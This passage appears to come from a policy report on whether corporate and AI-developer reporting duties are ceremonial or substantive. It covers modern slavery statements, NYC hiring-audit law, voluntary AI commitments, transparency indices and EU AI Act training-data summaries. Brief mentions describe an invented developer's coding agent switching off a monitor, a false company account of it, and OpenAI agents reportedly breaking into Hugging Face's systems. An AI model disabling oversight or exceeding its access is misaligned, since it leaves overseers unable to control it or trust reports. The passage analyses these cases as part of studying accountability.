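Decoupling is only possible if nobody looks closely. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupled organisations to avoid inspection, keep their goals vague and count things that are poor measures of results, such as how many pupils a school has taught. They didn't think this required bad faith, because staff and outsiders mostly trust each other to do their jobs. A report can therefore be ceremonial even if its author is sincere. The employee who writes the quarterly risk summary at Tarn AI, the invented developer, may believe every word of it without ever having spoken to the engineers who set the coding agent's permissions.

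Lauren Edelman showed in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) how the law can encourage decoupling. US civil rights law banned discrimination at work but defined it loosely, focused more on procedures than on results, and was weakly enforced. Employers couldn't be sure what would satisfy a court, so they looked for visible ways to show good faith. Many opened equal-opportunity offices or wrote anti-discrimination rules, which Edelman called symbolic structures. These could reduce discrimination, but an employer could also have them and keep discriminating.

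In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and several colleagues found that federal judges had increasingly accepted these structures as evidence that an employer treated people fairly, often without asking whether the structures worked. Employers had in effect helped write the test that courts applied to them. AI developers could do the same with the safety frameworks they write under SB 53.

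Research on nursing homes gives reason to doubt that more precise rules would solve the problem Edelman describes. *Regulating Aged Care* (2007), by John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite, draws on many years of fieldwork in Australia, England and the United States. It describes what it calls ritualism, in which people carefully follow the procedures meant to achieve a goal but lose sight of the goal. American inspectors had more than 500 mostly specific standards to check, and homes became good at producing the paperwork. Australia for a time used only 31 broad standards, yet its inspectors agreed more reliably about which homes met them. American inspectors couldn't properly check 500 standards in one visit, so each concentrated on different ones.

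The broad standards worked in Australia because inspectors went into the homes and talked to residents. An official who only reads reports can't do this. A company can answer a vague question with a symbolic structure, or fill in every box of a long template without learning anything about its own risks.

### Which promises do companies keep?

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested when a formal commitment to self-regulate leads to better compliance. They studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised to police themselves under the EPA's Audit Policy, which rewards self-disclosure with lower fines.

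Facilities were more likely to keep their promise if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were also significantly less likely to keep theirs.

One explanation for why surveillance helped while threats did not is that surveillance continues after the promise, so a facility that does nothing risks exposure. A threat gives the facility a reason to make a promise, but little reason to keep it once the threat has gone. Short and Toffel emphasise motivation. They argue that self-regulation can draw on a company's own sense of what it ought to do, and that coercion may undermine that sense. They also argue that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

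Threats could still get more facilities to police themselves, even if a smaller share of those that promise follow through. Suppose a regulator politely asks 100 facilities to do this, and 20 promise to, of which 14 follow through. If it had threatened them instead, 60 might have promised and 24 followed through. The share of promises kept would fall from 70% to 40%, but ten more facilities would be policing themselves. So Short and Toffel's result is a better guide to how far a regulator should trust a promise than to how it should obtain one.

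### Modern slavery statements

Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 imposes a very light reporting duty. Companies that do business in Britain and have annual turnover of at least £36 million must publish a yearly statement of what they have done to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their operations and supply chains. A company may lawfully state that it has done nothing, as the law firm Osborne Clarke notes in *Why are fewer businesses setting goals to combat modern slavery?* (2025). The Act sets no deadline for publishing the statement. It suggests topics to cover, but a company can ignore all of them, according to Travers Smith's *Modern Slavery Act*.

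If a company publishes nothing, the Home Secretary can ask the High Court for an injunction ordering it to publish. No Home Secretary has done so. The government blames the cost and the difficulty of assessing compliance, according to Linklaters' *UK government responds to House of Lords select committee report*. An injunction would only force the company to publish the statement the law already required, which could be a single sentence. Both *p* and *F* in the deterrence inequality are therefore close to zero.

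Many companies didn't do even this. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a campaign group that ran a public registry of the statements, assessed more than 16,000 of them over five years and found persistent non-compliance by 40% of companies (*UK Modern Slavery Act missed opportunities and urgent lessons*). A minimal statement costs very little, so cost can't explain this. Some companies may not have known about the duty, and others had probably noticed that nobody enforced it.

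The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre also found that the statements companies did publish were often general and didn't deal with the risks in their own industries and regions. In *We Scored Every FTSE 350 Modern Slavery Statement*, Gad and Young (2026) scored statements from Britain's largest listed companies with a software tool they had built. They say most companies treat the statement as a compliance exercise, drafting it, getting board approval, posting it online and moving on.

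Practice doesn't seem to be improving. Osborne Clarke cites government data showing that just over half of the companies set goals in their 2024–25 statements, down from more than three-quarters in 2023 and the lowest share since the data began in 2020. Some companies may still have goals but no longer publish them. The firm suggests that businesses fear a detailed statement will embarrass them if abuses come to light. They also have a reason not to look for abuses, because a company that finds forced labour at a supplier is expected to stay and help fix the problem, which takes time and money.

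Reviews in 2019 and 2024 recommended changes to the UK Modern Slavery Act. The government accepted most of them but at first carried out only those that needed no legislation, according to BIICL's *Strengthening transparency in supply chains in the Immigration and Asylum Bill*. In June 2026 it introduced a bill that would require companies to cover six topics in their modern slavery statements, publish them within six months of the end of their financial year and declare them accurate to the best of the signatory's knowledge. The maximum fine would be 1% of turnover or £1 million, whichever is higher. Parliament was still considering the bill in early September, according to GoodCorporation's *UK Modern Slavery Act reporting set to become more demanding* (2026).

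A company could still have no policy on one of the six topics, but it would have to say so openly and explain why. Travers Smith expects directors to ask harder questions before signing a statement that the company hasn't looked for slavery because it saw no need to. This would make an empty statement more embarrassing, although a company could still describe a policy that its buyers ignore. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Immigration and Asylum Bill policy brief* (2026) welcomes the stronger duty but says it needs to go further.

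### New York's law on hiring software

An outsider can at least tell from a company's turnover whether it should have published a modern slavery statement, but can't tell whether an employer should have published a bias audit under New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants have had to hire an independent auditor every year to test the tools for racial and gender bias. They must also post the results online and tell applicants that they use the tools. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day.

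The employer decides whether its tool is covered. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, for example when its score counts for more than any other criterion. Two employers could use the same software, give its scores different weight, and correctly conclude that only one of them has to publish an audit.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. These low counts don't establish widespread disobedience, because nobody knows how many of the employers used a tool that the law covers. The 18 reports would mean that 90% had published if 20 employers used one, but only about 9% if half did. Some employers may also have published an audit when they didn't have to. Wright and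 colleagues call it "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell whether a missing report breaks the law.

The researchers list seven possible reasons for a missing report. For example, an employer might use no automated tool, or it might have paid for an audit and decided to hide the result. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it had chosen not to use such tools for jobs in New York. That is a real change in conduct, but it would appear in a count of published audits only as a missing report.

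Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later collected 44 audit reports that were public by early November 2024. They looked for every available report, whereas Wright and colleagues had checked a sample of employers, so the higher count doesn't show that compliance had more than doubled.

The results employers published were suspiciously good. Audits report an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the most favoured group. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US discrimination cases often use 0.8 as a rough warning line, and only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below it. But in a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit and didn't publish it.

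These employers may have acted rationally. Local Law 144 doesn't ban biased tools, but federal law can make an employer pay for discrimination, and a published audit could help an applicant sue. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for not publishing at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. The unravelling argument fails here too, because an employer that publishes nothing may not use a hiring tool at all, so applicants can't assume the worst about it.

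In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) adds that the hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer.

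The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The department had taken the 32 names from work by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified companies with published audits. It had therefore checked only companies that had published an audit, which gives other companies another reason not to publish one.

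The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. But it would have seen little evidence even if most employers were breaking the law, because it relied on complaints that rarely reached it and reviewed only companies that had published. Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. (Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.)

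### Five signs of ceremonial compliance

Without seeing a company's internal records, an outsider can still look for signs that its report is a formality, though each sign can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | How to check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The text repeats from year to year | Compare successive reports, and reports from different companies | Nothing relevant has changed |
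| There is no bad news | Compare the report with court cases, press coverage and what staff say | Nothing went wrong |
| There are no numbers | Look for figures that could have come out badly | The subject is hard to measure |
| Nothing links the report to a decision | Look for a finding that led the company to change, delay or stop something | The decision is confidential |
| No reader responds | Find out whether anyone sent back questions or corrections | The reader had no questions |

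Numbers are the easiest of these to supply. The New York audits are full of them but reveal little about how biased hiring tools are in general, because employers could choose not to publish. The audits also left out 20% of the impact ratios because the groups were small, which the city's rules allow. Most of the missing figures concerned indigenous groups. Repeated text isn't always suspicious. Wright and colleagues found 18 reports, but only 13 were distinct, because some employers had posted the same report as their software supplier. The rules let employers pool their data for an audit, though Wright and colleagues argue that each employer should still have published its own report.

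A lack of bad news is more informative when outsiders know roughly how much to expect. If one developer reported no incidents in a year when every similar developer reported several, the difference would need explaining.

A link to a decision is probably the hardest sign of substance to fake. If Tarn wrote that it had delayed a release by three weeks after a particular test, dozens of employees would know whether this was true. But readers can use the signs to detect empty reports more easily than false ones. Tarn's false account of its disabled monitor contained bad news and an exact number, eleven minutes. Companies could also learn the signs and include a few harmless failures in every report.

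The last sign depends on the reader as much as the company. A government may fill in its biological weapons return carefully and still have almost no readers. Companies seem to adjust their effort to their audience. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied firms in China that were certified to international management standards. How well a firm followed a standard depended partly on what its customers wanted, how closely they monitored it and what sanctions it expected from them.

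### Can an empty report still do some good?

Some people defend formal reporting as a first step. Even to write a dull report, a company has to assign someone who needs records and has to ask colleagues for information. Once Tarn has published a statement that it monitors its agents, an engineer who wants better monitoring can quote it to managers, and a court can compare it with the company's logs. The torture reviews fit this view, since one review made almost no difference to a country's record but several seemed to help.

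Research on American workplaces supports part of the defence. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 and compared measures meant to bring more women and Black people into management. Diversity training did little, but giving a person or committee responsibility for progress led to the broadest gains. Edelman might have counted any of these measures as a symbolic structure, so such structures can have real effects, particularly if someone has to answer for the results.

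Modern slavery statements are a harder case for defenders of reporting. After about ten years of reporting, companies had the staff and records to produce a statement, yet fewer were setting goals. An empty report can also do harm if it takes up the time of the people who could fix the problem or helps a company argue that a stricter law is unnecessary.

To find out whether reporting builds capacity or is only a formality, researchers would need to follow the same companies for years and look at more than their reports. If reporting builds capacity, the people who write the reports should gain influence, such as the power to delay a product, and later reports should admit more problems and describe what the company did about them. If it is only a formality, companies should produce reports faster and at lower cost while their conduct stays the same.

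If Parliament passes the British bill, it could provide a test of whether years of formal reporting were useful. If companies that have published statements for a decade then produce more specific and accurate ones than similar companies that only recently passed the turnover threshold, this would suggest that the earlier reporting had helped. If the two groups did equally well, the new penalties would more likely explain any improvement.

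An authority could also run an experiment by sending detailed questions about their reports to a randomly chosen half of the companies that report to it, and none to the other half. If writing reports is enough to change a company, both groups should improve over the next few years. If companies need a reader who responds, the group that received questions should improve more. With a few dozen AI developers, the experiment could detect only a large difference, but a regulator with thousands of modern slavery statements could detect a smaller one.

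## Have AI developers kept reporting promises that no law backs?

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on the safety, security and openness of their models. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, and the White House created no system for checking whether the companies kept them.

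### How 16 companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

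The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The average for public reporting, which covers what companies publish about their own models, was 64%. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also serves as advertising. Only five published safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

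The companies had promised to reward outsiders who find and report flaws in their AI systems, but the average score for this commitment, called third-party reporting, was 34%, and half of the companies scored zero. Fewer companies kept this promise, possibly because they can't control what outsiders find the way they control what they write about themselves. The comparison is rough because only two indicators covered third-party reporting, so a company could score only 0%, 50% or 100%.

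### What public evidence can miss

Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. If a company scored zero on another commitment, it might have done nothing, done the work without announcing it, or published the evidence where the researchers didn't find it. The most likely explanation depends on the commitment. A company has good reason to keep quiet about how it protects its model weights, the numerical values that a thief would need to copy a model. But a reward scheme for outsiders is of little use if outsiders haven't heard of it, so a zero on that commitment probably means the company had no scheme.

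Scores can also be too generous. The researchers relied on companies' own documents, so Tarn AI, the invented developer, could earn a point by describing a security programme it had never put in place. Companies averaged 92% for labelling AI-generated images and audio partly because half of them made no image or audio models and got the points automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

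The paper's scoring is also inconsistent. It gives the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because Palantir gets 0% in the text and 100% in the table.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a promise had changed a company's behavior. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish their evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. Downs and his co-authors made the same point about treaties, which states often keep because they require little change.

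### A transparency index with a moving yardstick

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is closer to a repeated request. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored leading developers three times on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the wages it pays people who prepare its data. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Rishi Bommasani, one of the researchers, hoped that companies would want to improve once they saw how they compared with competitors.

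| Edition | Companies | Who supplied the information | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched for it | Original 100 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | Same 100 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers prepared the other six | Revised, and several made harder | 41 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same indicators as the first edition, so easier questions can't explain the 21-point rise. Some of the rise may have come from a different mix of companies or from public information the researchers had missed in 2023. But where a company's report contained information it had never published before, the company had changed its behavior because it was asked.

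The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators and raised the standard for several others, so a vague answer that earned a point in 2024 could earn nothing if repeated in 2025. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time.

These four newcomers probably can't explain the whole fall. They would all have had to score about zero for the other nine companies to average 59, roughly the same as the 2024 average. If the newcomers averaged 20, the others averaged only 50. Harder indicators and less openness could explain the rest of the fall, but the averages don't show how much each contributed. Researchers could find out by scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators. Until then, the comparison doesn't justify the certainty in the title of Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the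 Decline* (2025).

Participation is better evidence of changed conduct. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the six companies that submitted no report. Four were the index's newcomers, but Anthropic and Mistral had been included before. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

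Some companies did improve. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, despite the harder indicators. Amazon moved from last place in 2023 to the middle of the ranking in 2025, alongside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The researchers think these five large companies want to avoid a low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, a ranking can push the worst performers to match their competitors, but not to go further.

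The 2025 edition of the index appears to be the latest. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2026) republishes its results in a journal, without new scores.

### Google's late model card

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 is a more direct test than an index, which can show that companies disclose little without showing that any of them broke a promise. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Google and 15 other companies signed a set of safety commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they promised to publish their models' capabilities and risk assessments, and to disclose whether outside organisations, such as government safety institutes, had been involved in testing.

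Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro free to the public on 25 March 2025. It published nothing about safety tests at the time, according to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that the model had no model card, a document describing how developers built and tested a model, because the release was "experimental". Six days later, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google was also promoting the model as its most capable yet.

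Later that month, Google published a six-page model card that one AI governance expert called meagre and worrying. In Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*, Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had broken its commitments, and it promised a more detailed technical report with the final version of the model.

Google's defence depends on what counts as a release. If the promise applied only to finished products, Google could still keep it by publishing the safety report later. But that reading would let a company decide when its promise takes effect by choosing how to label a model. Calling this model experimental didn't limit who could use it, and a safety report is most useful before people start using a model.

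In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. They asked it to set a specific timeline for publishing safety evaluations of future models. A spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

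The episode can't show whether such letters work, because Google had published the card about four months before this letter. Press criticism came before the card and may have sped up its release, but Google might have planned to publish it then anyway. An open letter from individual lawmakers is also less threatening than the committee's letters to British universities, which warned of a public hearing.

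Google came third of 16 in the White House study, so it was not unusually secretive. People noticed the missing card partly because Google usually published one. A company that has never published safety reports may attract less criticism for leaving one out.

### Reports to the OECD

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. Since February 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that works on economic policy, has published companies' reports on how they follow the code. The reporting form has 39 questions, and the OECD encourages companies to update their answers every year.

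The OECD's public list has 25 reports for 2025 and 35 for 2026, as of 19 November. Sixteen of the first 25 organisations filed again, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Those that did not include AI21 Labs, SoftBank and Amazon, although Amazon's first report dated from the end of October 2025, so a yearly update would have been less than three weeks late. Meta, Nvidia and xAI don't appear in either year.

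The number of reports rose mainly because of organisations that are far from the frontier of AI, such as RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and a Korean preparatory school that has filed twice. So the increase doesn't mean that the public is learning more about the most capable models.

Pledges to report did not reliably predict which organisations would do so. When the OECD launched a simpler version of the form in May 2026, more than 50 organisations pledged to complete it (OECD, 2026). By 19 November, only about 20 of them, not including Mistral, had filed a report that year. Anthropic had filed even though it was not on the OECD's list of pledges. The organisations that pledged but had not filed may simply be slow, since the OECD accepts reports at any time, but it had asked those that wanted to be part of its next review to file by 1 September.

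In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 of the first reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused more on its models. Several marked multiple questions as "not applicable". The open-ended questions let very different organisations take part but make the reports hard to compare. It also isn't clear who is supposed to read the reports.

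The OECD (2025) was more positive, concluding that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. But it was summarising the organisations' own reports, which it doesn't check before publishing. Those who submit the reports are responsible for their accuracy. The form also focuses on how a company manages risk, which makes decoupling easy. Tarn could describe its incident procedures in detail without mentioning that its coding agent had switched off a monitor.

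### Why companies report voluntarily

*The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an article on the OECD's website, summarises interviews with 11 of the first 19 organisations to file. Companies that sell to other businesses used their reports to inform clients and partners. Others wanted to influence regulation or show that they were ready for it. Many said preparing the report was as valuable as publishing it, because departments had to coordinate, agree on terms and clarify who was responsible for what.

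Companies also have an argument against making every promise a legal duty. Wang and colleagues, who criticise the design of the White House commitments, accept that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue goals other than minimising legal risk. A company that could be fined for an inaccurate statement may let its lawyers remove anything uncertain, including information useful to researchers.

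At a meeting in Tokyo in 2025, several participants objected strongly to a draft system for scoring the OECD reports. They feared that rankings would discourage companies from taking part and encourage them to write their reports to score well. Evidence from the Transparency Index gives mixed support for these fears. AI21 Labs and Amazon both started with low scores and still submitted reports for the 2025 edition, but nearly half of the companies in that edition submitted none.

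These reasons help explain why so many reports describe procedures. A company that reports to reassure clients, or to look competent while trying to influence regulation, has little reason to admit a failure. The benefits inside companies may be real, but the evidence for them comes from organisations that had already chosen to take part.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and it creates no new legal duty. Trump characterised the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI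 Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, and keep them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

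The third layer goes further than the Hiroshima reports because someone outside the company would examine the evidence. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't set up a common auditor or require a single testing method. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors who check different things, and customers would struggle to compare the results even if they saw them.

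Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) that the controls and audits should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. The accord says that the companies will carry out the steps whether or not the law requires them, and that it may make sense to turn them into law later. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, suggests that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed. Even without a new statute, a company that ignored the accord might then find it harder to defend its conduct in court.

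OpenAI has provided the clearest evidence of follow-through so far. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company signed agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study or test AI models. Depending on the assessment, these groups can see unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

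OpenAI said that public reporting from independent assessments could give people a clearer view of how laboratories manage risk, and that the agreements support its commitments under the accord. But it had other reasons to sign them. Its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, California had just sued OpenAI, and it had worked with outside evaluators for years. The accord may have influenced the timing or scope of the agreements, but OpenAI might have signed something similar without it.

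The White House has also followed up by agreeing deadlines with the six companies at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each will "aim to" have its board committee meet to review its compliance.

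These dates make the promises easier to check than those made in 2023. Anyone will be able to see whether a company has announced its process by the end of the year. But outsiders will learn whether its auditor found anything serious only if the company or the auditor tells them.

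## What did AI developers report before and after the EU could fine them?

Unlike the White House accord, the EU AI Act legally required developers of new general-purpose models to report from 2 August 2025. The EU could not fine them for failing to do so until 2 August 2026. If the threat of fines increases reporting, developers should have reported more after fines became possible, or shortly before.

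In July 2025, more than 45 companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the Act by two years and complained that its guidelines were unclear. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied, "There is no grace period. There is no pause," according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025). The duties began on schedule, but the EU could not issue fines for the first year, which in effect gave companies a grace period.

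### What the template asks for

The AI Office published its template for the training-data summary on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template as a six-page form with three parts. In the first, the provider identifies itself, the model and the broad kinds of data used to train it. In the second, the provider describes the sources: public datasets, private datasets, material scraped from the web, user data, synthetic data (generated by other AI models) and any other sources. In the third, the provider explains how it respected copyright owners who had opted out of AI training and how it removed illegal content.

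The most revealing item is probably a list of the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content the provider scraped from them. A newspaper that finds its site on the list has good reason to think that the model trained on its articles, but the owner of a small site outside the top 10% cannot tell from the list whether the model trained on its content.

Other parts of the form require little detail. Providers can give the size of their data in broad ranges and say less about data they have licensed, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Just in time*. They must post the summary on their own website and wherever else they distribute the model by the time it goes on sale in the EU. Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that the Commission won't audit the content itself but can act on complaints. Orr (2026) argues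 in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a full account of a dataset's contents leaves out the practices, standards and reasoning that shaped it.

### What developers published in the first year

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began, and described its training data in one sentence. Google released Gemini 3 in November, and Mistral released its third series of models in December. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reprints everything about training data in the three companies' model documents, a total of three short passages. The table compares these passages with some of the template's items.

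| Item in the template | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Mistral 3 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public or scraped web data | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Data from third parties | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| User data | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned, with two products named |
| Synthetic data | Not mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Size of the data | Not given | Not given | Not given |
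| Most-scraped web domains | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The companies named most of the categories on the form but did not fill in any of them. A copyright owner could learn from these passages only that the models had trained on public web pages, which was already well known. Open Future, a think tank, had wanted a stricter form, but the passages fall short of the existing one even on a lenient reading.

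All three companies had also signed the EU's Code of Practice, in which they explicitly accepted the duty to publish a summary. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had called the code unworkable shortly before. Signing therefore didn't reliably predict whether a company would report. It may still matter later, because the Act requires the Commission to consider a company's code commitments when it sets a fine, though it doesn't specify whether they should make the fine smaller or larger. A signatory might hope for leniency, but it would have a weak case if it had ignored its own commitment.

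Some smaller developers did fill in the form. For *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries until 12 January 2026 and found five. They graded them on 242 points, 46 of which concern scraped data, and on clarity, completeness, consistency, correctness, accessibility and ease of understanding. Four summaries passed, including the one for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the one for Apertus, a Swiss open-source model, which got top grades throughout. The summary for Microsoft's Phi model failed.

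None of the five summaries came from OpenAI, Google, xAI or another leading developer. Microsoft, a very large company, did file one, so size alone didn't prevent filing, but its summary was the one that fell short. The grades measure completeness better than accuracy. Correctness is one of the six qualities, but an outsider without the training data can check a summary only against other public information.

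In March 2026, an AI Office official described the same pattern, saying that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information, including the mandatory summary. The official wanted companies to be more proactive even though the Office couldn't yet enforce the rules (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). This was a weak form of repeated demand, because it named no company and set no deadline.

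### Why did the largest developers hold back?

Unclear rules don't seem to be the main reason large developers disclosed so little. OpenAI released GPT-5 only two weeks after the template came out, so it could reasonably have needed longer. But Google had almost four months before Gemini 3, and small teams of researchers completed the form. Large developers have more data to describe, but they also have far more staff. If confusion had been the main obstacle, we would expect them to have published late or badly, as Microsoft did, rather than repeat much the same few lines they wrote for earlier models.

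Open Future suggests that the companies were delaying, each waiting for another to publish the first full summary. Suppose five developers trained on the same disputed collection of books, and the copyright owners can afford to sue only one. The first to publish a full summary becomes the obvious target. If all five publish on the same day, each has a one in five chance of being sued. Each developer would therefore rather wait, even if it intends to publish eventually, and a year without fines lets it do so without penalty.

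Waiting only makes sense if companies would lose something by publishing, though, and they disagree with their critics about what they would lose. According to Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, xAI is suing to block California's training-data law and says it is protecting its intellectual property and its right to free speech. Open Future doubts that the European summaries would reveal any real trade secrets. It thinks all the major developers train their core models on nearly everything publicly available, so their lists of domains would look almost the same.

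If that is right, copyright is a more convincing explanation than secrecy. A list that matches everyone else's reveals nothing to a competitor but can still help a publisher in court. A developer with an unusual source of data would have a better claim to secrecy, although the template already requires less detail about licensed material. Open-source developers published first, which fits both explanations, because a developer that already releases its datasets has few secrets left and adds little to its legal risk by summarising them. Outsiders cannot see how much weight the large companies' lawyers gave to each concern.

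The result is close to what the deterrence inequality predicts. Developers tended to publish an honest summary if it would cost them little, and those facing a high cost published something vague. Tarn AI, the invented developer with an expected copyright cost of $50 million, would also have published something vague.

### The requests of August 2026

Before August 2026, a developer could decline to answer the AI Office's questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory that month (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

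The date of the first compulsory requests is uncertain. Mondaq gives Saturday 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported them on 26 August. Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of the 29th, so Mondaq may have used the date of her post. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September without naming the recipients, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

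Accounts also differ on how many companies had to explain a missing summary. Mondaq reports more than 30. But Virkkunen said in October that about ten companies with the most advanced models got questions about safety, and about 20 got questions about copyright and training data (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The "more than 30" in Borak's report covers both groups, so about 20 is more likely.

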